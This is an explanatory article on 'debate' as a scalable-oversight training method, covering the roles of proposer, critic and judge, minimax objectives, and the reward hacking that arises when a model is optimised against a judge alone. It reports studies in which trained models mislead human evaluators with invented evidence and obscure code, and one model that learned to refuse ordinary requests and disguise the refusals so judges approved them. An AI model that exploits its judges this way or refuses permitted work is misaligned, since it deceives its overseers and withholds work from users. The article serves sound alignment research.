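# Debate as a game in which the proposer seeks the answer that survives the strongest critique

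## The game between proposer, critic and judge

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. In its simplest form, one model answers a question, a second model argues that the answer is wrong, and a judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads both and decides whether to accept the answer. The first model is rewarded when the judge accepts the answer, and the second when the judge rejects it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has since become one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise the training of systems whose work they cannot fully follow.

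### Why a judge supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This has worked very well where a program can do the scoring, for example by checking the numerical answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on a piece of code. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a broader task, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent is given a question and perhaps some data. It must then make a long series of decisions, many with several plausible options, and meet unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Scoring such a project takes human judgment, and Li and colleagues expect even an expert to find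 the full output very hard to judge.

Developers who want to train on such tasks need another source of reward, commonly a judge's opinion. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the judges are people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is another model. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and using it to judge most debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) count summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values among the tasks where a judge has to stand in for an answer key. They also think it natural for developers to use a previous-generation model to judge the next generation, which means that a weaker model marks a stronger one. Such a judge will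 make mistakes, and those mistakes become part of the reward.

### The players

The proposer is the model that gives the answer, which is the only output of the game kept after training. The critic is the model that argues against that answer, and it is rewarded when the judge rejects it. The judge is the human or weaker model whose verdict supplies the reward. A frozen judge is one that stays unchanged during training. Names for the roles vary across papers. Kenton and colleagues call their generator and critic Alice and Bob. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) has a Proposer, a Responder and a verifier.

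*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the proposer writes a large change to a code base and the critic reviews it. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The proposer defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The critic then disputes one step, claiming that the library function it calls behaves differently. The proposer points to the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the live system runs another version. The judge can now look up that one small fact without having to read and understand the whole change, which is the attraction of the method.

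### The judge's score, with and without a critic

The judge reads only the question and an answer a, then gives the answer a score J(a) between 0 and 1, which can be read as the judge's degree of belief that the answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues ask a language model judge for a verdict eight times and use the share of votes in the proposer's favour as the proposer's reward, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) uses a judge that has to reply "yes" or "no". The score is the probability that the judge model assigns to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

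The critic then writes a critique, c, and J(a,c) is the judge's score for the same answer after reading both. The critic's reward is 1 minus the proposer's, so if the proposer gets 0.75, the critic gets 0.25. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use rewards from −1 to 1 and give the critic the negative of the proposer's reward, which makes the game strictly zero-sum. The best moves are the same in both versions, because theirs only shifts and stretches each player's rewards.

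The simplest objective for training leaves the critic out:

$$\max_a \; J(a)$$

In direct optimisation, the proposer seeks the answer that the judge scores highest when reading only that answer. Some of the literature calls this consultancy, after a hired adviser who wants to convince the client. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) defines consultancy as training a model to convince a judge with no opposing debater. Usage is not quite settled, because an adviser may also argue for the answer after giving it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes a judge who evaluates only the answer from one who has also read the proposer's one-sided defence of it, though nobody argues against the answer in either case.

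Idealised debate puts the critic inside the formula:

$$\max_a \; \min_c \; J(a,c)$$

Each possible answer has a lowest score, which is the worst the judge would give it across every critique that anyone could make. The proposer chooses the answer whose lowest score is the highest. Arcadia Alignment puts it almost the same way, writing that in the idealised limit the proposer "wants the answer that survives the strongest critique".

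"Worst" and "strongest" both refer to the effect on the judge. The formula has no term for whether a critique or an answer is true. Truth can affect the outcome only through J, the judge's response to what the two models have written.

### Three answers and two critiques

Suppose the question asks for a short program and the proposer can choose among three answers. Answer A is correct. Answer B looks better than A to the judge but is wrong because it fails on one unusual input. Answer C is poor and looks poor to the judge. The critic can choose between two critiques. Critique c1 gives the input on which B fails and shows the wrong output, so it is a real counterexample to B. Critique c2 is rhetoric, a confident attack that identifies no checkable fault. The scores in this example are invented.

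| Answer | Alone, J(a) | With c1 (counterexample to B) | With c2 (rhetoric) | Lowest score under critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B (plausible, wrong) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| C (poor) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Direct optimisation uses only the scores for answers judged alone, so it picks B, which scores 0.85. Idealised debate picks A because A has the highest minimum in the last column, at 0.60 compared with 0.15 and 0.05.

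Rhetoric lowers both scores by 0.10, so if the critic had nothing else, B would still win, 0.75 to 0.60. The counterexample changes the ranking because it lowers B's score by 0.70 and A's by only 0.02. Against A, however, rhetoric works better. A critic who wants the judge to reject a correct answer uses whatever hurts it most, so even in this example, where the better answer wins, the critic does not behave like an honest reviewer. The proposer also scores lower than under direct optimisation, 0.60 against 0.85, although its answer is better. A higher reward is therefore a poor sign of a better answer when comparing training with and without a critic.

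The order of max and min in the formula follows the order of play. The proposer commits to an answer first, and the critic then replies to it. Because the critic has read the answer, it can choose a critique that targets the answer's fault, and so hold the proposer's score to 0.60. If the critic had to choose a critique before seeing the answer, it would do worse. The proposer would give A against c1 and score 0.68, or give B against c2 and score 0.75, so the critic could only hold the score to 0.68. In general, moving second in such a game never hurts a player.

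The idealised formula makes the large assumption that the minimum is taken over every possible critique. A real critic is a model with limited abilities and can produce only some of these critiques. If no critic finds the unusual input described in c1, that critique drops out of the table and B's lowest score rises to 0.75. The formula then picks the wrong answer, just as direct optimisation did.

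### Giving the proposer a reply

Many versions of the game add a rebuttal, a further turn in which the proposer answers the critique before the judge decides. Write r for the rebuttal and J(a,c,r) for the judge's score after reading all three texts. The ideal solution becomes

$$\max_a \; \min_c \; \max_r \; J(a,c,r)$$

The proposer chooses the answer that will score best after the critic's most damaging critique and the proposer's best reply to it. The critic chooses its critique knowing that this reply will follow. A critique that sounds damaging but can be answered well is now worth little, so the critic should prefer one that has no good reply.

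In the invented example, the proposer of A might answer the rhetoric by asking for one input on which the program fails, and this might raise the judge's score from 0.60 back to 0.69. The proposer of B has a harder task, since the program does fail on the input given in c1. Suppose the best reply raises the score from 0.15 to 0.20. The choice is still A, and the margin is wider. This pattern depends on the judge's ability to tell an effective reply from an empty one, because the formula gives the proposer of a wrong answer the same extra turn as the proposer of a right one.

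The example that Irving and colleagues used to introduce the game in 2018 shows how much another turn can change. Two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time, and the judge leans back towards Alaska. Bob then points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. In the proposal, the debate continues until one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind.

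Bob in that example offers a destination of his own, as both players do under the original rules. Both agents see a question and state answers, which may be the same, then take turns making statements up to a limit. The judge sees everything and names a winner, and each agent tries to maximize its probability of winning. In the proposer–critic game, only one player has an answer to defend. This version also goes back to the 2018 paper, whose theoretical part has Alice choose a statement x to make the judge say yes and Bob choose a reply y to make the judge say no. Alice wins if there exists an x such that for all y the judge still says yes. If yes scores 1 and no scores 0, "there exists, for all" becomes max and min, and the value of the game is 1 exactly when some answer wins the judge's acceptance whatever the critic says. Irving and colleagues used this form to work out how hard a question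 a limited judge could settle in principle, and Lechner and colleagues still define their verifier by the same alternation, over any number of rounds.

### What training keeps

Debate, as Irving and colleagues defined it, is a way of producing training rewards, and the formulas above make most sense in that setting. Debate can also be used to answer a user's question, with a panel of models arguing and a judge announcing the result, which is how people often picture it. Lechner and colleagues complain that earlier theoretical work largely overlooked the training use, because it analysed the game between two debaters who already know the judge and paid little attention to how a model would learn the right answers from playing.

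In each round of training in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer receives a mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a visible solution. The critic reads the problem and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique. The judge, a smaller frozen model, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The votes determine the rewards for the proposer and the critic, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make better-rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. A single model plays both roles under different instructions, so each update has to work for both. In the version with a rebuttal, the proposer's second turn earns the same reward as its first.

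The critic and the judge finish their work when training ends. Irving and colleagues note that, at the time of use, agents can stop once they have stated their answers, although an agent could run a debate internally to strengthen its answer first. A forum post, *my personal research agenda version 1* (2026), argues more firmly for dropping the critic after training, because a critic that filtered the deployed model's answers might persuade the judge to reject honest and useful work. The post compares this with models trained against a classifier, a program that flags bad outputs. Researchers evaluate those models without first passing their answers through the classifier. The advice is debatable where a wrong answer would do serious harm and a second opinion is easy to get. But it accurately describes how most researchers in this line of work set up their experiments, so they should measure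 how well the proposer answers without the critic.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are in fact correct. Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that are in fact correct. If the deployed system consists of the proposer alone, its users get the benefit of the proposer's accuracy and never meet the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this into their definition of success. For them a debate protocol, meaning the rules and rewards of the game, succeeds if every equilibrium leads the proposer to answer almost all questions correctly. (An equilibrium is, roughly, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing alone.)

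If a proposer is wrong on every question and the judge rejects every answer, judge accuracy is 100 per cent and proposer accuracy is zero. Because the two measures can differ this much, Lechner and colleagues count losses and mistakes separately. Their proposer loses each round where the verdict goes against its answer, and the critic loses each round where the verdict goes for that answer. A mistake is a round in which the proposer's answer differs from the truth, whatever the verdict. The proposer's losses and mistakes both fall to zero if the judge is sound, both players know how the judge decides, and both play perfectly. Otherwise, the proposer can win with a wrong answer or lose with a right one.

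A less extreme case, again with invented numbers, shows that a fall in judge accuracy need not mean training has failed. Before training, the proposer gets 50 of 100 questions right. The judge accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers and rejects 45 of the 50 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. After training, the proposer gets 75 right, but the critic has also become more persuasive. The judge now accepts only 50 of the 75 correct answers and rejects 20 of the 25 wrong ones, so its accuracy has dropped to 70 per cent. A correct answer still has a two-in-three chance of acceptance, compared with one in five for a wrong answer, so the proposer still gains by being right. Arcadia Alignment makes the general point that proposer accuracy can rise without a rise in judge accuracy, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

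Judge accuracy is also a crude measure of how informative that signal is. When a proposer is right 95 times in 100, a judge that accepts everything is 95 per cent accurate but gives the proposer no useful feedback. Kenton and colleagues instead report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the verdicts correlate with the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and near 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and it is less distorted than accuracy when right answers far outnumber wrong ones. They track the coefficient alongside proposer accuracy throughout training and treat a steady fall in the coefficient as evidence of reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's errors.

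Older experiments mostly measured the judge's accuracy, and some could not meaningfully measure the proposer's. In the study by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, debaters answered two-option reading questions, and the researchers assigned them the wrong option half of the time. Proposer accuracy means little when debaters cannot choose their answers, so the natural measure was whether the judge could pick the right side. Newer studies let the proposer write its own answer to an open question, which makes proposer accuracy measurable if the correct answer is known. Debate is meant for tasks that lack an answer key, so researchers test it on tasks that have one and hide the key from the judge and both players. Kenton and colleagues use competition-style mathematics problems, and Arcadia Alignment uses programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. The key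 does not affect the debate rewards, and researchers use it only to count how often the proposer was right.

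## Rewarding the proposer with the judge's score alone

Models are usually trained on tasks without an answer key by optimising the judge's score directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, call reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback the predominant method for such tasks. Adding a critic to this method requires extra resources.

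### The case for leaving out the critic

In their debate runs, Kenton and colleagues used about half of every training batch to train the critic, and cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. The proposer therefore took longer to reach its best accuracy. Because the two roles shared weights, progress in one could interfere with the other, and separate weights would have doubled the memory needed. Rewarding the proposer with the judge's score alone avoids these problems because there is only one player and one objective, and it also gives the judge less to read.

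The judge doesn't have to be very good, provided that better answers score higher on average, because reinforcement learning averages over many verdicts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a version of this for noisy comparisons in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, an annotator compares two answers and picks the better one with a probability above one half, which rises with the difference in quality. The annotator compares each of m answers with every other, and each answer's score is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. Any single comparison may be wrong, but as m grows, the expected gap in quality between the top-scoring answer and the best one shrinks to zero.

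Developers can also address a judge's errors in several ways that are simpler than adding a second player. They can stop training before the proposer learns to exploit the judge, or reduce the reward as the proposer drifts further from the starting model, which keeps its answers close to the kinds that the judge handles well. They can combine the scores of an ensemble of judges, so that one judge's mistake counts for less, or give the judge a rubric of specific things to check for each task. If the judge is a reward model, meaning a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer, they can periodically update it with human labels on the proposer's latest outputs.

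Direct optimisation sometimes does very well without any of these. In experiments by Arcadia Alignment, selecting for the judge's score alone raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on grid puzzles but lowered it on other tasks.

### Why the highest score favours the judge's mistakes

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an account of their research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate the objection with a physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson. This rewards lazy and incorrect answers. One question in their experiments asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, but to many people it will sound just as plausible that the level falls because the air escapes, and writing that answer takes no physics. Barnes and colleagues expect a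 reward based on human evaluation to fail in this way for an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics, even if it works well for weaker systems.

The forum post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* describes a powerful optimiser that gets a reward of 1 when people like its answer and 0 when they don't. The optimiser will produce answers that seem good, but some will have hidden flaws with disastrous consequences. The post stresses that this requires no malice, because the reward never defines what makes an answer good. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that direct judging can fail when a task is too complicated for a person. In their comparison with complexity theory, direct judging can settle only questions in NP, which are roughly those whose answers are quick to check given the right evidence.

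Some simple algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Split the judge's score into two parts:

$$J(a) = q(a) + e(a)$$

Here q(a) is the score that the answer deserves, and e(a) is the judge's error, which is positive when the judge overrates the answer. Let b be the best answer available and a* the answer with the highest score. Since a* scores at least as high as b, it follows that

$$e(a^*) - e(b) \;\ge\; q(b) - q(a^*)$$

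The right-hand side is the quality lost by choosing a* instead of b, and it is never negative. So if direct optimisation does not choose the best answer, the judge must have overrated the chosen answer, relative to the best one, by at least the amount lost. In the earlier invented example, the wrong program B scored 0.85 and the correct program A scored 0.70. If B deserved 0 and A deserved 1, the judge's errors were +0.85 for B and −0.30 for A. These differ by 1.15, which is more than the loss of 1.

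How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the mild case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If the error averages zero and the average quality is q̄, then the expected quality of an answer with score j is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid J=j] \;=\; \bar q + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}\,(j-\bar q)$$

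When quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality and the other half is luck. If the error has three times the variance, only a quarter of the gain is in quality. In both cases a higher score still means a better answer on average, so random error of this sort makes training less efficient but doesn't push it toward worse answers. The proof by Aouad and colleagues deals with this kind of error, and asking the judge for more votes reduces it.

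Systematic error is more dangerous. Here the judge overrates the same wrong answer every time, so eight votes are no better than one. Best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, shows the effect without any training. Rank a pool of N answers by the judge's score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest, and draw n of them with replacement. Arcadia Alignment gives the probability that best-of-n selects the answer of rank r:

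$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

The first term is the probability that no draw outranks this answer, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. For the top answer out of 100, P rises from 1 per cent with one draw to about 10 per cent with ten draws and 39 per cent with fifty.

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 answers are correct, 35 are plainly wrong, and 5 are wrong but more convincing to the judge than the truth. The plainly wrong answers take ranks 1 to 35, the correct ones 36 to 95, and the convincing errors 96 to 100. When the formula is summed over ranks 36 to 95, everything cancels except the two ends:

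$$\text{accuracy} = 0.95^{\,n} - 0.35^{\,n}$$

The table also shows the average score of the selected answer, using the earlier example's scores of 0.20 for a plainly wrong answer, 0.70 for a correct one and 0.85 for a convincing error.

| Draws, n | Accuracy of the selected answer | Its average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.76 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.80 |
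| 50 | 8% | 0.84 |

The first few draws help a lot because they nearly always include something better than a plainly wrong answer. After that, extra draws mainly raise the chance of including one of the five convincing errors, which would then be selected. The judge's score keeps rising throughout. This judge would still pass many tests of quality, since it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one seven times out of eight. But selecting the highest score favors the wrong answers that it scores above correct ones.

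A better judge delays the decline. Accuracy falls to about half when the number of draws, n, reaches 0.7 divided by the share of convincing errors. That takes about 14 draws if 5 answers in 100 are convincing errors, 70 if 1 in 100 are, and 700 if 1 in 1,000 are. Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because it also changes the pool of answers. Each time a convincing error earns a high reward, the update makes similar answers more likely, so errors that were rare at first can become more common.

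### Experiments with a hidden standard of quality

To measure this decline, researchers need a standard of quality that they keep out of the training reward. Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which served as the fallible judge. They optimised a language model against a small reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

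For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve describes the change in the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The variable d is the distance between the optimised model and the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how soon the curve turns down. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000, which is better support than a fit made after the fact. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their curves turned down later. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which the researchers considered too weak to manipulate a reward model actively. They warned that their laws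 might not hold for models that could.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would be fooled too, which the earlier experiment had not done. They used two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. For the questions, they trained one reward model on evaluations of arguments for this task and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

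The researchers then hired 35 readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
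|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the rise in accepted errors only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so different questions don't explain it. The evaluators didn't make less effort either, since students spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model, compared with 540 before training. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and defended wrong answers with fewer contradictions. The trained programmer wrote code that was harder to read and that, even when wrong, passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

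When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead in a control run, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This makes it fairly clear that the flawed reward was responsible, and that the model had learned to exploit weaknesses the reward shared with people. The models were small by current standards, and evaluators might have caught more errors if they had been given more than three to ten minutes. But the researchers think many people spend only about a minute on the feedback that developers collect.

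Language model judges can be exploited in the same way. Liu and colleagues repeated Gao's design with newer models. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, and trained smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. They then trained three language models against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, most of the trained models ended with perfect scores from their own judge, but all of their scores from the gold judge fell.

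Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, since the gold judge's score now kept rising as well. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround the refusal with text that convinced the judge it was the right response. It did so consistently in the roughly 100 examples they inspected. The trick still fooled the gold judge after they had rewritten its instructions several times to warn against it. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons. The model had been trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge, but the weakness it exploited was also present in much stronger judges that were not used in its training.

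Kenton and colleagues' judge-only proposer in mathematics first gained and then lost accuracy, but the harm from reward hacking may also spread beyond the task. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who observed that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour outside the task the model learned to exploit. If the harm does spread, a developer can't treat reward hacking as merely a loss of quality on that task.

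### How far the remedies go

Early stopping works if someone knows when to stop. In the invented example the best point is n = 3, but the judge's score rises steadily past it, so the score doesn't show where to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score. Kenton and colleagues point out that without ground-truth labels a developer can't tell where the peak is, and that overshooting it can do serious harm. Experts could label a sample of outputs at intervals, which is sensible where they can settle whether an answer is right, but debate is meant for tasks where even experts struggle. A stronger judge could serve as the monitor, but it can be fooled too. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge's score kept rising, so a developer who kept the version with the highest score would have kept the one that fooled the gold judge most.

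Penalizing drift from the starting model has much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on the distance from the starting model, with or without a penalty. The penalty just made the model settle sooner, although they suspected that other settings might give a different result. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty, and their models still learned to exploit the judge.

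Aouad and colleagues offer a way to choose the limit on drift without seeing the peak. If M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Divergence beyond about log M adds nothing to this attainable gain and risks overoptimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. This is the most practical form of the remedy, but because the limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons raise the allowed divergence by only 2.3. If the formula holds exactly, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the attainable gain by about a quarter. The theory also assumes that, for every pair, the annotator is more likely to prefer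 the better answer. It therefore doesn't cover annotators who reliably prefer a convincing error, as many of the evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues seem to have done.

Ensembles help, according to earlier research that Aouad and colleagues cite, but in the invented example the benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. One in eight wrong answers in that example is convincing. If two judges make their mistakes independently, only one in 64 wrong answers will convince both, and taking the lower of the two scores raises accuracy at 50 draws from 8 per cent to 73 per cent. If both judges are convinced by the same wrong answers, accuracy stays at 8 per cent. Judges that learned from similar text or from the same annotators will probably share many mistakes. The trick that Liu and colleagues discovered worked on judges from different model families, which suggests that ensembles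 of such judges may be vulnerable too.

Rubrics improve a judge without removing the incentive to exploit it. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write a rubric for each task and gave it to a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the rubrics raised agreement from 42 to 61 before fine-tuning and from 88 to 90 after it. Models trained against the fine-tuned judge with rubrics still learned to exploit it. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, as in the arithmetic above, but didn't prevent the decline. In this study, a judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of outputs did little to predict how well it would resist exploitation by a model trained against it.

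The judge could instead compare two answers rather than score one. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that people find this much easier. For example, it is easier to say whether one would prefer something else to pancakes for dinner than to say how good a suggestion pancakes are. Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions from the same proposer, and the proposer learned to exploit it faster than it exploited a judge of single solutions. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Asking the proposer to set out its solution in numbered steps, with limits on length, also failed, as accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

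Refreshing the reward model goes further, since each round of new labels can correct errors that the proposer has just started to exploit. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds split a total distance d equally, refreshing adds βd log k to the final gold score. Ten rounds would add about 2.3βd, and ten more only another 0.7βd. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Even if they do, refreshing corrects only the reward model's errors in predicting its labels, which come from people. If people accept 65 or 70 per cent of wrong answers, as in the question-answering results of Wen and colleagues, fresh labels will train the reward model to reward those answers too.

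Correcting that error requires human or model judges to get better at finding flaws in answers. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working longer than constrained optimisation or refreshed reward models because it uses the trained model itself to help the judge. The critic has the same weights as the proposer in their set-up, so it should get better at finding flaws as the proposer gets better at hiding them.

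## Why the strongest critique should favour the correct answer

A critic improves the proposer's answers only if its critiques weaken wrong answers more than correct ones. The holiday debate between Alaska and Bali gives a simple reason to expect this. Irving and colleagues point out that a judge who sees only Alice's answer, "Alaska", can't tell whether a better destination exists. Once Bob has said "Bali", the judge has the easier job of deciding which of the two places is better. Bob's answer works as a critique of Alice's because it shows the judge an alternative she passed over.

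Suppose the judge can rank any two destinations correctly but can do nothing else. If Alice names anything except the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins. If she names the best one, Bob has no winning reply, provided ties go to Alice. In the game's notation, c is now a rival destination, and J(a,c) is 1 if the judge ranks a at least as high as c, and 0 otherwise. The lowest score across all choices of c is then 1 for the best destination and 0 for every other. With 1,000 destinations, a judge working alone would need 999 comparisons to find the best, but in the debate the judge makes only one, because the players do the searching.

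The judge's preferences must be consistent. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, every destination loses to some other, and Alice has no reason to choose any of them over the rest. Alice must also stand by her first answer. If she says Alaska, Bob counters with Bali and she switches to Hawaii, Irving and colleagues say Bob should win because Bali beats Alaska. Without that rule, she could start with a poor answer and improve it only when challenged.

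### The condition for a correct choice

Write F(a) for the lowest score that any critique can give answer a:

$$F(a) = \min_c \; J(a,c)$$

Let R be the set of correct answers and W the set of wrong ones. Idealised debate chooses the answer with the highest F, so it is certain to choose a correct answer exactly when

$$\max_{a \in R} F(a) \;>\; \max_{a \in W} F(a)$$

If the two sides of the condition are equal, the game may produce either a correct or a wrong answer. Only one correct answer has to survive its strongest critique, so the critic can defeat a badly explained correct answer as long as a better explanation would survive. Every wrong answer, however, needs a critique that damages it enough. A proposer that searches well will find any wrong answer that lacks such a critique.

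A threshold t gives a version that is easier to check. With finitely many possible answers, the game picks a correct one if both of these statements hold:

$$\exists\, a \in R \;\; \forall c: \; J(a,c) \ge t \qquad\qquad \forall a \in W \;\; \exists\, c: \; J(a,c) < t$$

In words, some correct answer keeps a score of at least t whatever the critic says, and for every wrong answer, some critique brings the score below t. Any t that meets both conditions will do. In the earlier three-answer table, the correct program's lowest score was 0.60 and the best wrong program's was 0.15, so t could be 0.2 or 0.5.

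It also helps to compare the result with direct optimisation. Let D(a) = J(a) − F(a), the damage that the strongest critique does to answer a. A correct answer a then finishes above a wrong answer b when

$$D(b) - D(a) \;>\; J(b) - J(a)$$

The right-hand side is how much higher the judge scores the wrong answer than the correct one without a critique. In the table, this gap was 0.15. The strongest critique lowered the wrong program's score by 0.70 and the correct program's by 0.10. The difference, 0.60, was four times what the correct program needed to close the gap.

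The proposer's choice depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, so a critique that lowers every score equally leaves the choice unchanged. Suppose the critic learns an emphatic style that takes another 0.15 off any score. The correct program falls to 0.45 and the wrong one to 0. A judge who accepts answers scoring above one half would now wrongly reject the correct program, but the proposer still does best by writing it. If the style took off 0.60, however, both programs would score 0, the bottom of the scale, and the proposer would gain nothing by writing the correct one.

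### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

The requirement that an answer survive the strongest critique doesn't explain why critique should damage wrong answers more than correct ones. Irving and colleagues rest the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that experiments must decide whether this holds in a given setting.

One argument for the claim is that a wrong answer has at least one real fault, and the critic needs only one. Irving and colleagues want the judge to treat a single demonstrated flaw as enough to decide against an answer, even if the rest of the case sounds convincing. Confirming a flaw is also often much easier than finding it. A judge might never think of the unusual input on which a program fails, but can run the program on that input once the critic supplies it.

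Lies also have to fit with everything else the judge can check. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue before a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs a new lie for each reply, until the dispute comes down to one pixel that Alice can reveal. Irving and colleagues reported from informal games that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play, but they had not yet tested this formally.

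The judge may not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in which Alice claims that a lemma on page 1,729 is the first mistake. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from three others that both accept. The statements use terms from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but a judge who doesn't know the terms can still see whether the conclusion follows. Alice can't switch to attacking another lemma, because she has said this is the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, since it isn't clear how well people check reasoning about things they don't understand.

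### From checking a proof to judging a long exchange

Complexity theory makes the central claim exact in an artificial setting. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The players have unlimited computing power. The number of turns determines how hard a question the judge can settle.

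With no players, the judge works out the answer alone and can settle questions in P, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.

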